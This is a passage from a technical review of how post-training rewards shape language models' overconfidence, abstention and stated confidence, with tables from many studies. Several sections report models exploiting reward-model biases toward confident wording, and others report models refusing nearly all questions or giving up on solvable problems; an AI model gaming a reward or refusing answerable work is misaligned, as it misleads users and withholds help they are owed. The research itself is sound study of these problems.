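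In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) compared SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a model learns to match a stronger model's token probabilities. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems and measured confidence before, during and after the written reasoning by how concentrated the token probabilities were.

Confidence before reasoning predicted success best in the distilled model, with an average AUROC of 0.64. The reinforcement learning model scored 0.32, below chance, so it tended to be more confident on problems it failed. During reasoning, confidence was most useful in the SFT model, where stopping low-confidence attempts early raised accuracy on a 2024 competition from 19% to 27%.

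Once the reasoning was complete, the reinforcement learning model's confidence was the most useful for choosing among solutions. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a vote among the most confident tenth. For the reinforcement learning model, this was 5.4 percentage points more accurate than a vote among all the solutions, but for each of the other two models it was about 5 points less accurate. These results concern only how well confidence ranks problems or solutions, not whether it is too high. Still, they make it hard to say that any one method simply makes a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy.

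### Why a checkpoint comparison does not isolate the reward

In Tülu 3, the step from SFT to DPO replaced example responses with pairs of better and worse ones and also changed the training objective. The extra near-certain errors could come from the new text, the new objective or more training. The step from the base model to SFT also changed the format of the questions. Because each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, the increase under RLVR might have been smaller or absent without DPO before it.

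Using the same problems for every method removes only some of these differences. In Li and colleagues' study, the SFT model learned from solutions written by a larger model, while the reinforcement learning model learned from its own. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers need two training runs that start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts and algorithm but reward different responses.

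### Reward models that prefer confidence

Preference training is a natural stage at which to test changes to the reward function, since raters may favour confident wording, as Schulman suggested. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on truthfulness in language models, makes the same argument, but the relevant experiments have tested reward models instead of raters.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took responses from a standard test of reward models and made pairs that were identical except for a stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The reward models consistently gave higher scores to the copy with a confidence of 7 to 10 than to the one with 0 to 3, even when raters had rejected the original response.

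Human raters may not have directly taught the reward models to favour high confidence. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no explicit confidence scores, so the reward models probably generalised from something else, such as assertive wording.

Leng and colleagues corrected the bias in two ways, both using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO. In the first, PPO-M, they retrained the reward model before using it. They took a preference dataset and made two versions of each response, one with a high confidence score attached and one with a low score. They then trained the reward model to score the high-confidence version higher if raters had chosen the response, and lower if they had rejected it.

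Their other method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the confidence line, scores the rest of the response, and compares that score *r* with a running average *r̄* of recent scores. With the stated confidence *s* rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is

$$r + 2\,(r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5).$$

Suppose the running average is 2. A response that scores 3 gets a reward of 4 with full confidence and 2 with none. A response that scores 1 gets 0 with full confidence and 2 with none. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the response is better than average. A weakness of the formula is that the adjustment is linear in *s*, so the best choice is always full confidence or none, and a model that is 60% sure its response is above average has no incentive to report 60% confidence.

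The table gives simple averages for Llama3-8B over the six tests Leng and colleagues used, with the model answering directly instead of reasoning first.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.43 | 0.55 | 51% |
| PPO, prompts never ask for confidence | 0.41 | 0.55 | 54% |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.46 | 0.51 | 54% |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 0.56 | 54% |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 0.54 | 54% |

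The comparison between PPO-M and the row above it comes closest to isolating the effect of the reward. Both runs started from the same SFT model and used the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. Only the reward model differed, and correcting it lowered ECE from 0.46 to 0.37 with no loss of accuracy. This is direct evidence that a reward can cause a model to overstate its confidence.

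The PPO-M result is also evidence that the reward caused only a small part of the overconfidence. ECE was already 0.43 after SFT, before the reward model was used, and it was still 0.37 after PPO-M. AUROC returned to roughly its level after SFT, so PPO-M mostly undid the harm from the biased reward. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but when the prompts never asked for confidence, Llama3-8B had a lower ECE after PPO than after SFT in 9 of 12 comparisons. The biased reward seems to have been harmful mainly when responses included a confidence score.

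Newer reward models have a similar bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that then led a standard ranking. All five preferred a wrong answer stated without a hedge to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the hedge came before the correct answer instead, the models' accuracy at choosing that answer over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by removing the direction in the reward model's internal activations that corresponded to hedging.

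However, a biased reward model does not always produce an overconfident language model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used one of those five reward models to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using four random seeds. The model's stated confidence stayed at its starting level. It rose only when they added a penalty for long responses, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell.

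Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization pressure moving from one flaw in the reward to another, because sounding confident was an easier way to score well once length was no longer rewarded. The starting model had already been through post-training, so it may already have learned much of the preference for confidence. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer a model's behaviour from its reward model's preferences. It also means that a change to the reward unrelated to confidence can still alter the model's confidence.

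### Limiting how far preference training can push

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, but its objective can be changed. For each pair of responses, DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with where the model started. Call the size of this change, suitably scaled, the margin *m*. The strength of the push on a pair is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

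which is 0.5 when *m* is 0, about 0.12 when *m* is 2 and about 0.02 when *m* is 3.8. It never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap even if the model has no knowledge that would justify preferring one response.

Huang and colleagues added a ceiling to the margin in DPO, so a preference pair stops affecting training once its margin exceeds the ceiling. The ceiling is at most 3.8 and is lower for prompts on which the starting model was uncertain. They trained Mistral-7B on the same preference pairs with and without the ceiling, and counted near-certain errors on the 22,267 questions after different numbers of passes through the data.

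| Passes through the data | Near-certain errors, ordinary DPO | Near-certain errors, with ceiling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% |
| 5 | 2,045 | 1,610 | 21.3% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% |

The headline reduction of 35.3% is relative to a model that eight passes through the same preference pairs had made much worse. The starting model made 1,615 near-certain errors, and the ceiling had removed only 56 of those by the same point, so its main effect was to prevent new overconfidence. ECE rose even with the ceiling, from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten, though it rose further without it, to 0.410.

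Still, this experiment avoids the main problem with comparing checkpoints, because both runs used the same data, format and starting model. The difference in near-certain errors must therefore come from the objective. In Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary DPO did not keep widening the gap between the model's top two candidates for the next token, and the ceiling made almost no difference.

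## What happens when "I don't know" is rewarded above a wrong answer?

The usual ternary reward pays 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. In the earlier example of a GRPO group with two correct answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know", the binary reward gave the abstention a weight of −0.6. The ternary reward gives it about +0.4, so training makes abstaining on that question more likely. If overconfidence comes from the incentive to guess, a model trained with the ternary reward should guess less than a copy trained with the binary reward but otherwise identically.

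### One model, two rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, made this comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained both models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and used another language model to grade the answers. In the control runs, abstentions and wrong answers each lost a point. They also fine-tuned copies on the reference answers, without a reward. The table shows the results on CRAG when the models had no retrieved documents. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

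| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 47% |
| Llama, SFT | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% | 29% |
| Llama, binary reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | 43% |
| Llama, ternary reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 70% |
| Qwen, before training | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% | 39% |
| Qwen, SFT | 24.3% | 75.7% | 0% | 24% |
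| Qwen, binary reward | 35.3% | 64.5% | 0.2% | 35% |
| Qwen, ternary reward | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% | 74% |

The binary reward eliminated nearly all abstention. Llama declined 15.4% of the questions before training and none afterwards, which added 2.7 percentage points of correct answers and 12.7 points of wrong ones. The incentive explanation predicts this for a model that already abstains sometimes. But SFT also eliminated abstention and produced even more wrong answers, so a reward for guessing is enough to make a model guess but isn't necessary.

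Compared with the binary run, the ternary reward reduced Llama's correct answers by 4.1 percentage points and its wrong answers by 40.9. If Llama had declined the same 45% of questions at random, its correct answers would have fallen by about 19 points. Qwen's correct answers fell further, by 10.4 points, but random abstention at its rate would have reduced them by about 23.

With retrieved documents, Llama's rate of wrong answers was 43.5% before training, 39.5% after training with the binary reward, and 19.4% after training with the ternary reward. The effect of changing the reward is the 20.1-point difference between the two trained models. Wei and colleagues emphasise the larger drop from 43.5%, which includes the effect of training in general.

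They also varied the reward for abstaining in this setting, which moves the answer threshold:

| Abstention reward | Answer threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rose with the threshold. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 works best, but they judged the three models by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the same reward the middle model was trained on. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model in the bottom row would win by 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much an error harms the user.

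The result also depended on the grader. When a simple rule-based checker replaced the language model as grader, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and answered none correctly. Such a checker probably rejects many correct answers because of their wording, which makes answering look riskier than it is.

### Selective abstention or blanket refusal?

Blanket refusal would also reduce wrong answers. One test for it is to take the questions a model declines and give them to a similar model that always answers. If the abstentions are selective, the second model should do much worse on those questions than on the rest.

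Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, set two conditions for a model with an answer threshold *t*. The model should be right on at least a share *t* of the questions it answers. If it had answered the questions it declined, it should have been right on less than a share *t* of them. Random abstention can't meet both conditions, because accuracy would be the same on both sets of questions.

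Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested this directly by training copies of Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with penalties for wrong answers of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The copy with no penalty was the control. They counted a problem as declined if a model abstained in at least half of 16 attempts, then checked how often the control solved the declined problems.

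| Error penalty | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Control's accuracy on declined problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 75.2% |

The control solved 88.5% of all the problems but only 33.6% of those that the penalty-1 model declined, so the abstentions were clearly selective. A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and lowered the share of correct answers by less than one percentage point.

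Higher penalties removed more correct answers for each wrong answer they prevented. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced wrong answers by 2.5 percentage points and correct ones by 19. That trade is still worthwhile if each error really deserves a 10-point penalty. The intermediate penalties are harder to justify. By the figures in the table, the model trained with a penalty of 1 would also have scored best under penalties of 2 and 5, so the extra caution of the models trained with those penalties did not improve their scores.

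The prompts stated the penalty, so the copies differed in their instructions as well as their rewards, which is a possible confound. Mohamadi and colleagues checked this with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on multiple-choice medical questions from MedMCQA. Before any training with penalties, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 changed its abstention rate only slightly, from 6.6% to 5.9%. The reward must therefore account for most of the difference between the copies.

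Training that smaller model with penalties gave much less selective abstention than in mathematics:

| Error penalty | Questions answered | Accuracy when answering | Control's accuracy on declined questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 100% | 50.1% | – |
| 1 | 53.8% | 59.3% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 75.5% | 43.6% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 87.0% | 47.6% |

With a penalty of 1, the medical model declined 48% of its questions, which contained about 60% of the control's errors. The mathematics model declined 6% of its problems, which contained about a third of the control's errors. The medical model was not very good at identifying which of its answers were likely to be wrong, so it could avoid errors only by also giving up many correct answers. With a penalty of 10, it declined 99.6% of the questions, which is close to the best policy for a model that can't find a group of questions on which it is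 at least 91% accurate.

A third set of runs used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Without a penalty, Qwen3-1.7B solved about 84% and got most of the rest wrong. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5%, abstained on 19.5% and got about 3% wrong. It abstained far more often on the hard puzzles than on the easy ones.

Some of these abstentions may reflect limited time or effort rather than doubt about an answer. Responses had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and the prompt told the model to write "I don't know" if it could not finish in time. Of 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, 59% cited time or effort, as in "This is taking too long". The penalty may have partly taught the model to give up on long problems. It also gave up on some problems it could solve. The penalty-10 model abstained in 72% of its attempts at one puzzle that the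 control solved every time.

### When a small change in reward flips the behaviour

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct on MedMCQA with GRPO. They kept the reward at 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and varied the reward for abstaining. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

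| Abstention reward | Answer threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The questions have four options, so even a blind guess is right 25% of the time. With an abstention reward of −0.5, abstaining is therefore never better than answering, and neither model abstained.

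Granite then changed abruptly, from answering 93% of the questions at a threshold of 37.5% to answering 21% at 50%. Its accuracy when it answered everything was just under 50%, between those two thresholds. A model that could base its decision only on its overall accuracy would switch from always answering to always abstaining at that point, and Granite came close to doing so. Qwen changed more gradually. At the highest threshold it still answered 58% of the questions and got 82% of those right, which suggests that it had better information about individual questions.

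Jha and colleagues recommend moderate abstention rewards, from about −0.25 to 0.3, but their results don't support a single range for both models, Granite and Qwen. At 0.3, Granite answered no questions. At −0.25, Qwen gave more wrong answers than before training, and at 0 it gave about as many wrong answers as before training but fewer correct ones. The test set had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

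On the open-ended problems in MATH, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no abstentions to reinforce, a problem Goldberg had anticipated. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, Granite solved 66% of the problems, got 34% wrong and never abstained.

To give Granite examples of abstention, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on data in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, the model solved 35% of the problems, got 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. The untrained model got 54% wrong, so they describe the result as halving the errors while losing about 10 points of accuracy.

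The comparison with reinforcement learning alone is much less favourable. The fine-tuned model answered 31 percentage points fewer problems correctly and only 8 percentage points fewer incorrectly, and it was less accurate on the problems it answered (57% against 66%). Although it had learned to say "I don't know", it had not learned when doing so was worthwhile: under its own reward function, it averaged about −0.1 points per problem, while the model that never abstained would have averaged +0.32.

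### Can one model follow many penalties?

How often the models in these experiments abstain depends on the reward, but each trained model could have learned a fixed level of caution. A single model that adjusts to a stated penalty would be better evidence that it uses its estimated chance of being right. For example, it should give an answer to which it assigns a 60% chance of being correct when the penalty for an error is 1 point, but not when the penalty is 3. A fixed level of caution can't produce that change, because the question is the same both times.

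Wu and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to answer only when its confidence exceeded a stated threshold. For each mathematics problem, they drew a threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and deducted *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The model did not learn to use the threshold. On problems from a 2024 competition, its refusal rate hardly varied with *t*, and it refused too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

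Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success. They trained one model on MATH with a stated penalty drawn from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The model abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

Their explanation is that a model that ignores the stated penalty still faces an average penalty of 3.6. Learning one level of caution to suit that average is easier than learning to adjust it to each prompt. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 in fact did slightly better than the one trained on varying penalties. In Wu and colleagues' design, the average penalty has no upper limit, because *t*/(1 − *t*) grows without bound as *t* approaches 1. That may be why their model refused so often, although GRPO's rescaling of rewards would have weakened the effect.

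Wu and colleagues got better results by separating the estimate from the decision. The model gives an answer with a stated confidence *p*, and a rule outside the model withholds the answer if *p* is below the user's threshold. To train it without choosing one threshold, they averaged the reward over all of them. At each threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1. If every threshold is equally likely, the average is

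$$2pc - p^2,$$

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *q* of being correct, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* = *q*. The model therefore does best across all thresholds by stating its actual chance of being right.

On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the resulting model got 39.5% right when it always answered, slightly above the 36.1% for a control trained with a binary reward. AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.90. With the confidence threshold at 50%, the model either gave a correct answer or withheld a wrong one in 78% of cases, compared with 39% for the control. Withholding every answer would have achieved about 60%, so the model's confidence was useful for choosing which answers to withhold.

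It was less useful on the factual questions of SimpleQA, which were unlike anything in the training data. Training raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70, but the rule made the right choice in only 54% of cases. The model answered 5.8% of the questions correctly, so withholding every answer would have been the right choice 94% of the time. Training made the model better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, but its confidence was still far too high.

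This method can follow any threshold, but only because the outside rule applies it. The method is good evidence that a model can learn to estimate its chance of being right, but it doesn't show that the model's own decision to answer responds to the penalty for an error, which is what the incentive explanation is about.

### Adding questions that have no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, restored abstention by changing the training data. They used the model o3-mini to make competition problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary condition. They then trained four models with PPO, either on ordinary problems alone or on a set in which unanswerable versions replaced 10% of them.

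Ordinary training cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate from 30% to 8% on a set of unanswerable word problems written by people. When its training data included unanswerable problems, the rate was 85%. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was then 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary training. On MATH-500, a harder set, its accuracy was 72% after either kind of training. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, hardly changed when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, but it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions when the share was 30%.

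Changing the data had the effect expected from changing the reward, but it also changed which responses earned a reward. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the incentive explanation than it seems. Ordinary problems had the usual binary reward, so "I don't know" could never earn anything on them. On the unanswerable problems, it was the only response that scored 1.

The effect on incentives is easy to calculate for a model that can't tell the two kinds of problem apart. Suppose a share *u* of the problems is unanswerable, and the model has a probability *p* of solving an ordinary one. Saying "I don't know" earns *u* on average, and answering earns (1 − *u*)*p*. Abstaining is better whenever

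$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

With 10% unanswerable problems, the right-hand side is 0.11, and with 30% it is 0.43. With 50% it is 1, so such a model should never answer. The mixture of questions therefore acts much like the answer threshold. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on ordinary problems fell from about 55% to 45% as the share of unanswerable problems rose from 0 to 50%.

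A model that can recognise unanswerable problems faces a different incentive. If it knows that a problem has an answer, there is still no penalty for guessing, however poor its chances. The training therefore rewards the model for noticing that a question lacks information, not for noticing that it doesn't know the answer. DeepSeek-V3 failed to do the second when it gave wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, since that question has a definite answer.

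Shi and colleagues argue that their models learned the limits of their own knowledge, because the training carried over to SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of these after their training, compared with 9% after ordinary training. But they didn't test it on any answerable factual questions, so a model that refused everything outside mathematics would have scored at least as well.

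Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, avoid this problem by also measuring the share of abstentions that are warranted. One model they trained with DPO declined many of the questions it should have, but also many it should have answered. On a dataset that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, its accuracy was 69.6%, while models trained in other ways scored above 87%. Measuring only its refusal rate on unanswerable questions would have made it look successful.

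*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested both the change of data and the change of reward in one set-up. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia and answer questions that require several facts. Some runs started from the released model, and others started after SFT on 5,000 example searches by a stronger model. All the test questions had answers, so the model gave up a chance to be right whenever it refused.

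| Starting model | Change | Correct | Refused | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | None | 47.2% | 0.5% | 47.4% |
| As released | 30% unanswerable questions | 30.5% | 52.2% | 58.8% |
| After SFT | None | 54.4% | 0.2% | 54.5% |
| After SFT | 30% unanswerable questions | 55.7% | 1.8% | 56.7% |
| After SFT | Abstention reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |

The effects of unanswerable questions and of rewards for abstaining depended heavily on what the model had learned before reinforcement learning. The same unanswerable questions made one model refuse half the test but had almost no effect on the other. Rewarding abstention did change the model that had been through SFT, and its greater accuracy when answering suggests that its refusals were partly selective. A reward of only 0.05 for abstaining led the model as released to refuse 99.9% of the questions, although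 it could have received about ten times as much reward by answering.

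## What happens when a model is rewarded for accurate statements of confidence?

A reward for abstaining depends only on whether the model answers, so at best it teaches the model to judge whether its chance of being right is above one threshold. This does little to make its stated confidence accurate. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. They then told the model never to abstain and measured its stated confidence. ECE was 0.31, only slightly better than the 0.37 of a copy trained with the binary reward. Accurate stated confidence seems to require a reward that depends on the confidence the model states.

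### Why an honest probability scores best

The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting, is the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome *c*, where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The model's statement affects only (*q* − *p*)², which is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so honest reporting is optimal. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

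Many plausible scoring rules are not proper. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct. Under the Brier score, the average penalty is 0.40 for stating 100% and 0.24 for stating 60%. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, rather than the squared difference, the average would be 0.40 for stating 100% and 0.48 for stating 60%, so the rule would encourage exaggeration.

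The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln *q* for a correct answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. This penalty has no upper limit, whereas a Brier penalty never exceeds 1. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score.

A proper scoring rule gives a model no reason to answer well. It can write nonsense, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues therefore combined the Brier score with the usual reward for correctness in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The reward is *c* − (*q* − *c*)², which makes the stated confidence work like a stake:

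| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

The expected reward is 2*pq* − *q*², which Wu and colleagues also derived. An honest statement of confidence (*q* = *p*) earns *p*². Because *p*² increases with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. In theory, then, the calibration term does not reduce accuracy.

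### RLCR against the binary reward

Damani and colleagues trained two copies of the Qwen2.5-7B base model using GRPO without its usual division by the standard deviation. The training data were 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model often had to rely on memory or guess. The binary-reward copy wrote its reasoning and an answer. The RLCR copy also wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, then a confidence between 0 and 1.

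The table compares the two copies on HotpotQA questions that include all the necessary text, and on their average score across six other tests of trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
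| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the miscalibration on HotpotQA and more than halved it elsewhere. AUROC rose too. (A separate classifier trained to judge the binary-reward model's answers came close on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07.)

One test question was who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. Both copies gave a wrong name, but the binary-reward copy stated 100% confidence and the RLCR copy stated 25%.

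The average over the six other tests hides both overconfidence and underconfidence. On SimpleQA, the RLCR model got only 12% of the questions right and was still overconfident, with an ECE of 0.34, though far less so than the binary-reward model at 0.88. On CommonsenseQA, it got 91% right, and its ECE was 0.30, compared with 0.09 for the binary-reward model. With so few wrong answers, a gap that large must be mostly underconfidence. The binary-reward model states 85% to 100% confidence on nearly every question, which suits an easy test. RLCR seems to have taught the model a level of confidence suited to the training questions, which it only partly adjusted for new ones.

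The training data may also have made doubt easier to learn, because a missing paragraph is a visible clue that an answer is likely to be wrong. The RLCR model's AUROC was 0.80 on held-out questions with paragraphs removed, compared with 0.69 when every question had its paragraphs.

In another check, the researchers sampled several responses to each question and added up the model's confidence in the different answers. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. The RLCR model's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but went above it on other datasets.

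### Was it the reward or the prompt?

The RLCR model has a different reward from its control and also has to write about its uncertainty. To separate these two effects, Damani and colleagues tested each model with and without the written analysis. Each cell gives ECE on HotpotQA, then on the other tests.

| Reward in training | Without analysis | With analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.34 / 0.39 |
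| RLCR | 0.09 / 0.26 | 0.03 / 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, changing the reward lowered ECE by about 0.3 with or without the analysis, while adding the analysis lowered it by 0.03 to 0.06. The reward also had the larger effect on the other tests, but by a smaller margin. Asking a model to analyse its uncertainty is therefore a weak substitute for rewarding accurate confidence. But the prompt changed only at test time. The RLCR model had written analyses throughout training, so the experiment can't show how well it would have learned without them.

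Some of RLCR's advantage could also come from practice at stating confidence, since the binary-reward copy never did so during training. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a better control in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. All their models stated a confidence from 0 to 100 during training, with the same prompt and a bonus for giving a valid number. In the control runs, the rest of the reward depended only on correctness.

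The difference in ECE remained. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Big-Math, a large set of mathematics problems, ECE was 0.32 under the correctness-only reward and 0.02 under the RLCR reward, while accuracy was 67.4% and 66.8%. On HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed, ECE was 0.55 under the correctness-only reward and 0.06 under RLCR, while accuracy was 42.0% and 41.7%. So practice at stating a confidence number does little to reduce ECE unless the reward depends on whether the number is accurate.

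In these control runs, which rewarded only correctness, average stated confidence on the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs rose from 81% before reinforcement learning to 97% afterwards. The reward could have raised confidence indirectly. If a model's correct responses to a question tend to state higher confidence than its wrong ones, reinforcing the correct responses also reinforces high confidence. The prompt may have contributed too, since it included a statement that the model's confidence would affect its score, which was untrue in these runs.

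### Does the result hold for other models?

Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two more models. For OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, ECE was 0.38 under the binary reward and 0.09 under RLCR. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.36 under the binary reward and 0.23 under RLCR. Accuracy under the two rewards differed by less than a percentage point for each model.

In *RL-ARC*, a separate team (Lee and Lee, 2026) ran the comparison on three models trained on Big-Math and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems and six tests from other fields. Each cell gives the result under the binary reward, then under RLCR.

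| Starting model | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, other tests | Accuracy, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 → 0.22 | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.50 → 0.20 | 47.6% → 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.32 → 0.16 | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.48 → 0.22 | 47.2% → 51.0% |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.53 → 0.28 | 40.5% → 42.1% |

RLCR improved calibration in all six comparisons, but the near-perfect ECE on HotpotQA looks like a favourable case. The claim that RLCR does not reduce accuracy is less well supported. The Llama model's accuracy on mathematics fell by more than seven percentage points, and its ECE there barely improved.

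The reward formula is one possible reason for the lost accuracy. With a binary reward, raising the chance of success by 10 points adds 0.1 to the expected reward from any starting point. Under RLCR, a model that reports its true chance of success, *p*, has an expected reward of *p*², so going from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The best policy is still to answer as well as possible, but improving on hard problems adds less reward than it would with a binary reward.

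### Raising the price of overconfidence

If a reward really controls stated confidence, penalizing overconfidence more heavily should produce less of it. Tan and colleagues tested this with eight rewards, ordered by how heavily they penalize overconfidence. The correctness-only reward penalizes it least, and the RLCR reward is in the middle. Every reward except the correctness-only one makes honest reporting optimal, and those seven differ in how heavily they penalize inaccurate confidence.

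The second column of the table shows the expected reward that the model loses by stating 90%, then by stating 10%, when its answer has a 50% chance of being correct. These values are calculated from the researchers' formulas. The other columns show how far average stated confidence exceeded accuracy after training, in percentage points. A negative number means underconfidence. "HotpotQA-M" is HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and DeepMath is a set of harder mathematics problems.

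| Reward | Cost of stating 90% / 10% | Qwen2.5-3B, Big-Math | Qwen2.5-3B, DeepMath | Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA-M | Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 / 0 | 32 | 57 | 55 | 38 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.02 / 0.07 | 18 | 8 | 23 | 33 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.08 / 0.17 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.12 / 0.17 | 2 | −3 | 12 | 14 |
| RLCR | 0.16 / 0.16 | 2 | −1 | 6 | 15 |
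| Underconfidence-1 | 0.21 / 0.15 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.29 / 0.13 | −4 | −4 | 6 | 16 |
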